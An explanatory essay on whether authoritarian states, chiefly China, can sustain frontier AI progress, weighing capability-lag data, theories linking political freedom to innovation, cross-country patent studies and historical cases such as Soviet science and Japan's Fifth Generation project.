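# Can authoritarian systems sustain frontier AI progress, and how should forecasters judge it?

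## What does it mean for an authoritarian system to sustain frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. In recent years nearly all of them have come from a handful of American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their closest rivals work in China, where the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and voters cannot remove it. China's position near the frontier is in tension with an old idea in political thought, that a country needs free inquiry and free institutions to stay at the forefront of science. Forecasts of where powerful AI will come from in 2030 depend a good deal on whether that position will last.

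An authoritarian system is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and whose rulers limit speech, association and independent courts. "Sustaining" frontier AI in such a state could mean at least four things: its companies build one of the world's best models once, they stay close to the best for years, they lead, or the country spreads AI through its economy faster than its rivals do, with or without the best models. The answer may differ for each, and many arguments about China seem to come from people answering different questions.

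### Which states count as authoritarian

The most widely used classification of political systems comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to its ratings, which cover 202 countries and territories as far back as 1789. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basics such as free expression. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without enough freedom for them to be fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, as well as equality before the law.

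Under this scheme, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were closed autocracies in 2025, and Russia was an electoral autocracy. Nord and colleagues now class the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over 50 years, but note that it might still belong in the higher category. They also list it among the countries where academic and cultural expression became substantially less free between 2015 and 2025. American labs kept their lead through these changes, but a year or two is too short for weaker institutions to have a visible effect on AI models.

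The authoritarian category is very mixed. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies at the end of 2025 (84 to 105, depending on how borderline countries are treated), including North Korea, Singapore, Hungary and India. Only China among them has companies whose models compete near the top of world rankings, so it has to be the main case. The Soviet Union is useful because it competed in science with a richer democratic rival for four decades, and its history is complete enough to check forecasts made at the time against what happened. Russia, which inherited much of Soviet science, and the Gulf monarchies, which have a lot of money to spend on AI, help to show what political control looks like without China's size.

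### The Chinese institutions and companies

The Communist Party ranks above the Chinese government and sets its aims. Beijing has made leadership in AI a national priority, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). China's leaders also worry about the technology. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political and ideological security, according to ABC News' wire story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

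Two state bodies matter most for research in China. The Ministry of Science and Technology sets science policy and directs large national programmes. It also oversees the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which awards peer-reviewed grants for basic research, much like the US National Science Foundation. Together they shape what Chinese academics are paid and promoted for.

Companies, however, build the best-known models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Its breakthrough in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards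 and Innovation, put Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Alibaba, the e-commerce giant, makes the Qwen family. Gul also names ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, among many others, and counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models.

None of the four is a government laboratory. The question is therefore whether a political system can keep firms like these supplied with chips and talented people and allow them enough freedom to work, rather than whether officials can invent anything themselves.

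### Five terms

Companies do not always let the public use their best models. The "released frontier" counts only models that people outside the company can use, so it can lag behind what companies have built. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic abruptly withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos. While they were unavailable, the released frontier was less advanced, although Anthropic still had the models and knew how to build them.

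*Capability lag* is the time, in months, between one country reaching a level of ability and another matching it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By that comparison, the lag was about six months.

*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train, test and run models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand.

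An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights within days of its launch, so that other organisations could host the model on their own machines and alter it, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. For example, if a university pays a bonus for each published paper, a professor might split one study into three papers, which raises the university's paper count without adding to knowledge. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on the questions in a public test can raise its score without making it much more capable.

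### Where things stand in December 2026

American labs lead. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. A common measure is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several evaluations (nine when it tested Kimi K3) into one score. On 26 October, the Korean technology reporter 박 (2026) wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 points, fourth in the world and three points below the best American model. China was once up to five years behind, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). Such rankings leave out any models that labs on either side have built but not yet shown publicly.

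### Reaching, staying, leading, spreading

A Chinese company has already reached the frontier, if that means placing a model among the world's top three for a time. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By that standard, the remaining question for forecasters is whether an authoritarian state can stay at the frontier.

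Staying at the frontier is harder to define. By mid-September, two months after its launch, K3 had dropped to ninth as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, and by late October its successor was back in fourth. Because a country's rank can change this much with each release, its lag in months is a steadier measure. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

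A country can hold a steady lag only by improving as fast as the leader does. A steady lag can also hide a widening gap in capability, because seven months represents more progress when the pace speeds up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire thinks this may already be happening, since American firms now use AI to develop the next generation of AI.

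No agreed number of years counts as "sustaining" frontier AI, so a forecaster has to choose one and state it in a form that someone else can check. "China will remain competitive" is too vague to check. A usable question is whether the best Chinese model will stay within twelve months of the best American one on Epoch AI's index until the end of 2030.

Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI's record through 2025. A close follower knows that a result is possible, can often read how someone achieved it, and may be able to train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A leader lacks these advantages, so years of success at following are weak evidence about the ability to lead.

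Gul suspects that people are wrong to watch for a single Chinese company to beat the American labs on everything. On this view, that may never happen, and different firms will instead take the lead in different fields, as ByteDance has done in video with its Seedance generator. Some evidence supports this. By 박's account, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second in the world on the Artificial Analysis cybersecurity test in October, with a 57% success rate. But this view stretches the meaning of "frontier", because a country can have the best video generator and still be behind in the general-purpose models that write software and do research, which are what most forecasts are about.

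Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations fellow, argues that use matters more than the frontier. He considers the "adoption race" the most important contest between the two countries, and thinks models that are good enough, cheap and quick to deploy can win it. By his figures, DeepSeek V4 costs at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, and users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, already download more Chinese models than American ones. Gul adds that the MiMo models from Xiaomi, a maker of phones and household goods, accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, within a year of their debut.

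McGuire replies that a low price means little if the seller cannot meet demand, and DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. The download and marketplace traffic figures on Horowitz's side measure how widely Chinese models have spread among developers worldwide, but they provide very little evidence of whether factories and hospitals in China have changed how they work, which is what spreading AI through an economy means.

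### The trouble with one large case

Even a complete account of Chinese AI would only partly answer whether authoritarian systems in general can sustain frontier progress. China is the only one of 92 autocracies with companies near the frontier, but the United States is the only one of 87 democracies that leads, unless Britain gets some credit for Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch AI assigns to both countries. Most states of either kind are far behind. Mistral, the leading developer in France, a liberal democracy, released Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored about 139. Size and money clearly explain a great deal that regime type does not.

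Factors other than China's political system could account for its results, including a vast home market, a large supply of engineers and dozens of firms that compete hard with one another. American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, probably make Chinese labs look weaker than they would under their own institutions alone, and McGuire credits the controls with part of the American lead. Distillation probably makes the labs look stronger. The seven-month lag could therefore overstate or understate the effect of authoritarian rule.

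China's own history does not settle the question either. The country was a closed autocracy when it was years behind the AI frontier, and it still is one now that it is months behind, so that classification cannot explain the change. Either something else changed, or the Party began to govern technology differently within the same type of regime.

Counting companies does little to fix the shortage of cases on whether Party rule helps or hurts. A dozen Chinese labs all operate under the same Party, so for this question they are closer to one case than twelve. They are more useful as separate cases for other questions, such as whether university spin-offs do better than offshoots of hedge funds. Better evidence on Party rule comes from variation in control within one country, such as a rule that Beijing tightened in one year and relaxed in another, or a field of science that officials left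 alone while they policed a neighbouring one.

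## Why might political control slow innovation, and why might it not?

Twenty years ago, few people expected China to compete seriously with the United States in technology. Most scholars thought a dictatorship could copy advanced technology but would struggle to invent it, mainly because scientists need open criticism, rulers fear newcomers, subordinates hide bad news, and state funding keeps unsuccessful projects going. Chinese AI could escape some of these problems and still suffer from the others.

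### Scientists need open criticism

In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and others try to disprove them, so a government that punishes dissent makes its own mistakes harder to correct. Economists now call the claim that democracy promotes innovation the Popper hypothesis. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, focused on who chooses the research question. His definition of academic freedom, which ProMarket quotes, starts with the right "to choose one's own problem for investigation". Nobody can tell in advance which line of research will work, so thousands of scientists following their own hunches should find more than a planner would. The sociologist Robert Merton added that scientists must share their results and question every claim, whoever makes it.

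Censorship hinders innovation even when nobody goes to prison. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, compare it to a tax on information. In 2013, for example, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole web. They also cite a psychology experiment in which people who thought an observer was checking up on them lost interest in their task, while people who thought the observer was there to help became more interested. People who have lost interest tend to take the quickest route to an acceptable answer, which makes them less likely to find a new one. The psychology findings come from laboratory tasks, though, and Karpa and colleagues note that most Chinese citizens do not seem to resent digital surveillance so far.

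How much political control matters for AI progress depends on the kind of work. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) argues that early-stage research benefits from freedom, while late-stage development benefits from hierarchy and clear direction. Frontier AI needs new ideas, but it also needs people to clean data, keep thousands of chips running and test one version after another. Companies everywhere organise that work from the top. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep much of their research secret. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had helped to build the atomic bomb in a secret military programme, although in 1946 Oppenheimer quoted Fermi in praise of "an intensive freedom of the individual scientific worker".

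Chinese labs can also get criticism from abroad. Their engineers read papers from American and European universities, and when the labs publish a model's weights, people around the world look for its faults. Chinese censors have little reason to care about an argument over training methods. Like the other advantages of following, this one would shrink if China took the lead, and it would also shrink if foreign labs published less.

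### Rulers fear newcomers

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson, are the best-known proponents of the argument from power and property. *Why Nations Fail* (2012) distinguishes inclusive institutions, which let many people take part in the economy and keep what they earn, from extractive ones, which concentrate power and income at the top. Markets alone do not make a country inclusive, since the Soviet Union also had them, as Acemoglu told Fortune (2026).

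A new technology makes some old businesses worthless and some outsiders rich. Rich outsiders can fund a ruler's rivals, so a ruler who benefits from the existing order has a reason to block them. Investors who know that officials can seize a successful company or ruin it with a new rule have reason to invest less, even in years when officials seize nothing.

Acemoglu applied this reasoning to China in a 2022 essay for Project Syndicate, after Xi Jinping secured a third term as Party leader. He thought that because growth had produced a large middle class, greater repression was perhaps the only way for the Party to keep its monopoly on power. He pointed to the 2021 crackdown on Alibaba, Tencent and other technology companies, after which, in his view, Chinese firms cared more about staying in favour than about innovating. He added that China was behind in AI and that its problems would intensify.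 His prediction is hard to score because he gave no date or measure, but Chinese AI has done better than a reader of the essay would have expected, with DeepSeek releasing R1 a little over two years later.

In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues, against the pessimists, that China's leaders found a way around what Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma". In this dilemma, a ruler who keeps tight control harms growth, but one who loosens it risks being overthrown. Under what Lind calls smart authoritarianism, China's leaders gave entrepreneurs, students and scientists room to work, travel and join research networks abroad, but kept universities and private media under Party oversight and stopped people from organising against the Party.

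Chinese censorship shows how a government can control politics while leaving room for business competition. Censors often slow down access to unwelcome material or bury it, which Lind says is less visible than a ban. Karpa and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year in the mid-2010s, mostly to change the subject. Under such a system, a new entrepreneur can bankrupt an older company without alarming the government, as long as he does not build a political following. The fear of newcomers that Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to rulers would then apply to only a few entrepreneurs.

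Lind accepts that political control does some harm. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, that Xi knows some of his policies harm the economy, because he is balancing innovation against political control. Lind (2025) writes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that the technology crackdown, which she dates from 2020, destroyed a huge amount of wealth, but that the government has eased up considerably since 2023. She counts such swings as part of smart authoritarianism, which makes her theory hard to use in a forecast because both a crackdown and an easing would fit it. A forecaster would have to decide in advance how much tightening, and for how long, would count against the theory.

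It is also hard to know how much credit the strategy deserves. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (2026), a review of Lind's book, Nicholas Bequelin, a China analyst at Yale Law School, gives much of the credit to China's timing as a low-cost exporter during globalisation, its vast home market and its entrepreneurs overseas. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan modernised in similar ways under quite different political systems. Bequelin also notes Lind's concession that the old problems of autocracy are starting to show under Xi.

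Lind and Acemoglu disagree less than their reputations suggest. Lind does not claim that autocracies innovate better than democracies, and she thinks China may never overtake the United States. According to Bequelin, much of her case concerns process innovation, meaning cheaper or better ways to make and use existing things. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that innovation is much harder under a despotic state, but did not call it impossible. After DeepSeek's success, Acemoglu maintained in an essay published in the Oman Observer as *A Sputnik moment for AI?* that top-down control hampers innovation. He called DeepSeek "far from conclusive proof" that extractive institutions can produce innovation as powerful or as durable as inclusive ones can. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether China's success can last, which one good model cannot settle.

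### Subordinates hide bad news

Officials whose promotions depend on good numbers have a reason to inflate them. Journalists or opposition politicians may expose this in a democracy, but without them a ruler may spend money for years based on a false report. In the Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu described Xi as surrounded by yes-men and predicted more blunders like the "zero-COVID" policy. Karpa and colleagues describe a related problem in AI research, where local governments often hold back data that would help work on self-driving cars or speech recognition because officials fear that sharing it could get them into trouble.

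China's rulers have partly solved this problem by censoring selectively. Karpa and colleagues report that Chinese censors leave much criticism of the government online and target posts that might lead to collective action, so Beijing can still learn what its local officials are doing wrong. Lind cites the political scientist Jessica Teets, who found that civic groups under Party supervision also help officials spot social problems.

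For AI models, the information problem is probably smaller than in most areas of government. Foreign testers such as CAISI publish scores for Chinese models, and customers leave if a model is bad, so Chinese developers can't mislead officials for long about a weak model. Failure is easier to hide in work that only officials inspect. The greater danger may be a mistake at the top that nobody dares to correct, such as a sudden ban or another crackdown on technology firms. Such mistakes are rare but can be very large. A forecaster who takes the problem seriously should therefore give more weight to a sudden collapse in Chinese progress, but need not expect slower progress in an ordinary year.

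### State money keeps failing projects alive

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned companies in the socialist bloc rarely went bankrupt because the government covered their losses. He called this a "soft budget constraint". Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to cut costs or abandon a bad idea. This is especially harmful in research, where most projects fail and much of the skill lies in stopping them early. Acemoglu saw something similar in China in 2022, when he wrote that problems from politically motivated lending were piling up and that the quality of academic research was improving only slowly despite much more government support.

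The companies behind the best Chinese models do not fit Kornai's description well. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that was spending its own money, and Zhipu has shareholders who can sell. Because each company has dozens of competitors, the failure of one matters little to the country, and officials have less reason to rescue it than to rescue a state steelworks that is a town's main employer.

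Competition between provinces may also help innovation. Karpa and colleagues note that the Chinese bureaucracy has been very good at getting officials to meet targets such as economic growth. A provincial leader with such a target has reason to court promising companies, and founders can try another city if one ignores them. Provinces can also try different policies at the same time, and Beijing can copy those that work. But officials with the same target tend to back the same industries. Lind mentions Chinese complaints about "involution", in which firms compete ever harder for shrinking profits.

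Central direction also has advantages. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) presents the argument that autocratic governments can settle disputes quickly and steer researchers towards national priorities, and gives China and Vietnam as examples of fast technological catch-up. China produces more doctoral graduates in science and engineering than any other country, according to Lind, and most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China.

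The pessimists accepted that dictatorships could mobilise money and workers. They thought this was enough for the early stages of growth, when a poor country builds factories with other people's technology, but would stop working once the country had to invent. AI blurs this distinction because much recent progress has come from applying more chips, data and engineers to public methods. If that continues, a state that mobilises people and money well should stay close to the frontier. The pessimists' argument would regain much of its force if the next advance came from an unfashionable idea that no official would have funded.

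### What the cross-country studies found

Economists have tried to measure whether political freedom promotes innovation, usually by counting patents. Democracies have more patents, but they also tend to be richer and have better universities, which may explain the difference. One way around this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in patenting in countries that became democracies with the change over the same years in countries that did not. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used this method on 156 countries between 1964 and 2010 and found no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

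Wang, Feng and colleagues reached the opposite result from Gao and colleagues in *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (2021). They used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, with a method designed to account for any effect of innovation on democracy. Seo and Lee criticized both studies in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (2024), arguing that Gao and colleagues used a statistical model unsuited to patent counts and that Wang and colleagues included applications from foreigners, which makes countries with big markets look more inventive than they are.

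Seo and Lee then ran their own tests on 101 countries from 1997 to 2018. They counted patents granted in the United States so that every country faced the same examiners. In a simple comparison, democracies had about 90% more patents than autocracies with similar income, population, trade and research spending. The gap fell to about 47% with a model suited to count data, and to 6% when they also compared each country only with itself over time. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from lasting differences between countries, such as their history or culture, rather than from democracy itself.

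Even comparing a country before and after it democratises can mislead. Acemoglu et al.'s *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) shows that countries tend to democratise after a temporary fall in GDP. Growth afterwards may therefore just be recovery, and the same could be true of a rise in patenting.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether democracy affects innovation indirectly, through free markets and the free flow of information, in 121 countries between 2000 and 2010. Only the information route, measured with an index of press freedom, mattered. They estimated that an autocracy that became a democracy would gain about 6% more patents through it. But the remaining effect of democracy was negative, and freer markets and information together offset only about 16% of it. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that censorship harms innovation, but not to the claim that democracy helps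 overall.

Audretsch and colleagues found the largest effects, but they studied academic freedom instead of democracy. They covered 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, using a V-Dem index that combines expert ratings of factors such as freedom to research and university independence. After controlling for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later and 29% more citations five years later. A rise of that size in the index is large, about a third of the distance between the least and most free cases in their data.

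The effect depended heavily on the country. The same rise in academic freedom went with more than twice as many patent applications among the 25 countries with the most patents, but about 5% fewer outside the top 75. This fits Tang and Tang's argument that liberty should matter for innovation only once a country reaches a certain level of development. Of the results in this literature, this one should worry Chinese planners most, because China is now among the countries where freedom appears to matter most.

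Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. Experts had to rate academic freedom many decades after the fact. To estimate the causal effect, the researchers used a country's past level of democracy to predict its academic freedom. This works only if democracy has no other influence on innovation, and economists still disagree about whether that is true. The researchers also lacked data to test why freedom would raise patenting.

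### Why these averages say little about AI

Gao and colleagues, like Seo and Lee, estimate what happens when a country becomes a democracy. China and the United States contribute almost nothing to these estimates because neither changed regime during the years studied. The estimates come from countries that did, very few of which were close to the technological frontier. A forecaster who applies them to China is assuming that it would respond like the average country that changed regime.

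Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI. Labs keep many of their best methods secret, and a trivial patent counts as much as one for a major discovery. Most importantly, studies of this kind estimate an average, while frontier AI depends on a few exceptional companies. The average country in Audretsch and colleagues' data filed 3,449 patent applications a year, but the standard deviation was 28,948, because a few countries file so many. A country of 1.4 billion people can be less inventive than its size would predict and still have enough talented engineers for several excellent labs.

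The effect of political control may also differ from one technology to another. Karpa and colleagues drew on earlier research, without running a regression of their own, to argue that authoritarian institutions still harm innovation in general, but that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could be an exception because it needs so much data. An authoritarian state collects a great deal of data through surveillance and can pass it on to companies, which has helped Chinese firms in facial recognition. They predicted that the United States would keep its lead if progress came to depend on new ideas, and that China might overtake it if large datasets mattered most. They noted that nobody had yet tested their hypothesis comprehensively.

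Karpa and colleagues identified this advantage in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Street camera footage is of little use for training a model to write software or prove theorems, and a shortage of chips seems to have held back Chinese labs more than a shortage of data. The advantage is probably real but narrow.

The cross-country estimates are even less informative about the gap between two countries when both are changing. Between 2011 and 2021, the academic freedom index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 in the United States and 0.12 in China. If Audretsch and colleagues' main estimate applied to both, the United States would lose roughly 15% of its patent applications and China roughly 12%, so the gap between them would hardly change.

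## What do past authoritarian powers show, and how well were they forecast?

Case studies of individual countries are often a better guide to a contest between two countries than averages across 150, because historians can trace what a government did and what happened to its scientists afterwards. The Soviet Union, for example, banned genetics in 1948 but put the first satellite into orbit nine years later.

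### The bomb and Sputnik

Stalin decided in 1945 to push for an atomic bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists several things that helped them. The interior ministry ran the weapons sites directly. The state had recruited German specialists, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, and its spies passed on American secrets. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which nobody in the American project could know in 1942.

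Soviet rocket development followed a similar course. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the Soviet Union took home 400 German scientists and technicians after the war and spent a decade building missiles of increasing range. In August 1957 it announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. The missile was so unwieldy as a weapon that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site.

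In both cases the leadership knew what it wanted, gave the project priority for people and materials, and could tell whether it had succeeded, since no official can fake a nuclear explosion. The military value of nuclear research also gave physicists some protection from the Party. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that ideologists had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and that only the research's military value stopped it.

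Frontier AI has some of these features, since foreign testers can check a Chinese model's abilities. But a bomb programme reaches its goal once the bomb explodes, while the AI frontier moves every few months.

### Genetics under Lysenko

Soviet genetics was well respected abroad in the 1920s, and American geneticists such as Hermann Muller went to work there. The leading Soviet geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries, hoping to end hunger. In 1930 he wrote to a colleague that the conditions of research were "continuously improving". The police arrested him in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

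Stalin's collectivisation had wrecked Soviet farming, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials wanted a quick remedy. Geneticists promised better crops in four or five years, but Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist who rejected statistics, promised them in two or three by chilling seeds before sowing. By 1935 this method had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, and Lysenko blamed enemies for its failures. That explanation appealed to Stalin, who also shared Lysenko's belief that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

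Borinskaya and colleagues report that 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 members were shot between 1936 and 1938. Biologists nevertheless kept criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when he told the academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report. That autumn the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Genetics did not properly return to Soviet education until after 1964, when biologists elsewhere had already been working with the structure of DNA for a decade.

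Lysenko lasted because his results were easy to invent and hard to check. He promised Stalin wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare when 700 to 800 was normal, and he followed each failure with a new promise. He was also accusing the people who could have exposed him. Political control did its worst damage here because a ruler cared about the answer to a scientific question and had no quick way to find out he was wrong.

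The episode also shows that a forecast can mislead if it is made too early. A forecaster who judged Soviet biology in 1930 by its funding, talent and standing abroad would have been optimistic, as Vavilov himself was.

### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to base a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, although some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to use their own design. The planners hoped to save time and money, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, but the project fell at least three years behind schedule. A 1978 survey, *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, described Ryad as effectively a reverse-engineered System/360, important to the Soviet bloc but backward by Western and Japanese standards.

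Copying a machine takes years because the copier has to learn both how it works and how to manufacture it. IBM had moved on to its next line, System/370, before Ryad machines reached customers in significant numbers.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the lag to managers who put production quotas ahead of quality and had little reason to risk anything new. Separate institutes designed the machines, and sometimes had to redesign them because the factories could not build them. The report also mentions officials' fear that opponents of the regime could use computers. Only that fear has much to do with political freedom. The other causes come from central planning, which plays little part at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

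### The scientists Germany drove out

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a law forced Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their jobs. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Economists have since used the dismissals as a natural experiment, because the government dismissed them for their ancestry rather than the quality of their work.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how the loss of scientists and the wartime bombing of buildings affected research output. Losing 10% of scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted, while losing 10% of buildings cut it by only 0.05, and the damage faded. Countries can evidently rebuild laboratories much faster than they can replace scientists.

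The Nazis dismissed 93 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, and 26 of them found work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared 60 technology classes in which these émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

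The émigrés might have worked in fields that were about to grow anyway. To account for this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would be active, and the estimate rose to 71%. It fell noticeably when they accounted for each field's earlier trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, and established inventors did not become more productive.

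When expelled scientists go to a rival, the country that expelled them therefore loses their work and the rival gains it. The same reasoning applies to a democracy that turns talent away. For example, the American chemical firm Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

### South Korea and Taiwan

China's path has precedents in East Asia. *Innovation Lessons From China*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points to South Korea and to Linsu Kim's history of Korean technology, *Imitation to Innovation*. Under Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, the state steered cheap credit to chosen companies and expected them to export in return. Foreign customers provided a check that Soviet agriculture lacked, because a company could not meet its export target with goods that nobody abroad would buy. Taiwan's government, which ruled under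 martial law until 1987, funded chip research and provided about half the money to found the chipmaker TSMC.

South Korea and Taiwan caught up under authoritarian rule and then democratised. South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987, and Taiwan elected its president directly for the first time in 1996. Samsung became one of the leading memory-chip makers in the early 1990s, and TSMC took the lead in making the most advanced processors in the late 2010s.

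Two cases can't establish that a country needs democracy for the last step, especially as both countries were also getting richer and better educated. Both also democratized at about the time when they would have begun to show whether a dictatorship can stay at the frontier. China's progress can now provide evidence on that question.

### Forecasts that counted inputs

American analysts in the 1940s couldn't observe the Soviet bomb programme directly, so they based their forecasts on estimates of its uranium supply. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* described mid-1950, the earliest date, as only "remotely possible". The first Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date they had considered possible. According to the National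 Security Archive, analysts were still repeating the 1953 date three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

The analysts' reasoning was sensible but limited. The best American ore contained at least 50% uranium, while much of the Soviet Union's contained only 1 or 2%. Britain and the United States had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts used the American project's timetable as a template.

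The analysts also had good evidence that they were wrong. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons a year. Steury reports that the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that a project that large was impossible because they believed the Soviets did not have the ore, but Soviet miners had been working deposits in the Urals since 1946.

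Forecasters run a similar risk if they judge Chinese AI mainly by the number of advanced chips that American rules allow China to buy. The count may be incomplete, and Chinese developers may learn to do more with weaker chips. When a direct observation contradicts an estimate based on inputs, the observation usually deserves more weight.

Counting inputs can also make a rival look too strong. In 1982 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and talk. The Los Angeles Times (1989) recalled it as a planned multibillion-dollar effort, comparable to the moon landing. It alarmed the United States, where companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project's actual budget was ¥54.15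 billion, about $417 million, and that it had around 100 young engineers.

The main problem with Japan's Fifth Generation project was that its engineers designed their machines around formal logic, while the computer industry went another way. By June 1992 the government was offering the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper remarked that Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability. Japan was a democracy, so the failure shows a danger of state planning in general.

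### Forecasts that extended a trend

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the best-known American one of the Cold War, put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster, so that it might overtake as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By 1980 the textbook had moved those dates to 2002 and 2012, as Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) recounts, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

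Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks reported a constant ratio of Soviet to American output from 1960 to 1980 while claiming that the Soviet economy was growing faster. Readers could have caught the contradiction with simple arithmetic. An economy half the size of its rival catches up in 23 years if it grows about three percentage points a year faster, or in 36 years if it grows about two points faster. Growing that much faster for two decades would have closed most of the gap by 1980. Levy and Peart blame the error partly on textbook authors who assumed that the Soviet economy was efficient and paid little attention to its institutions.

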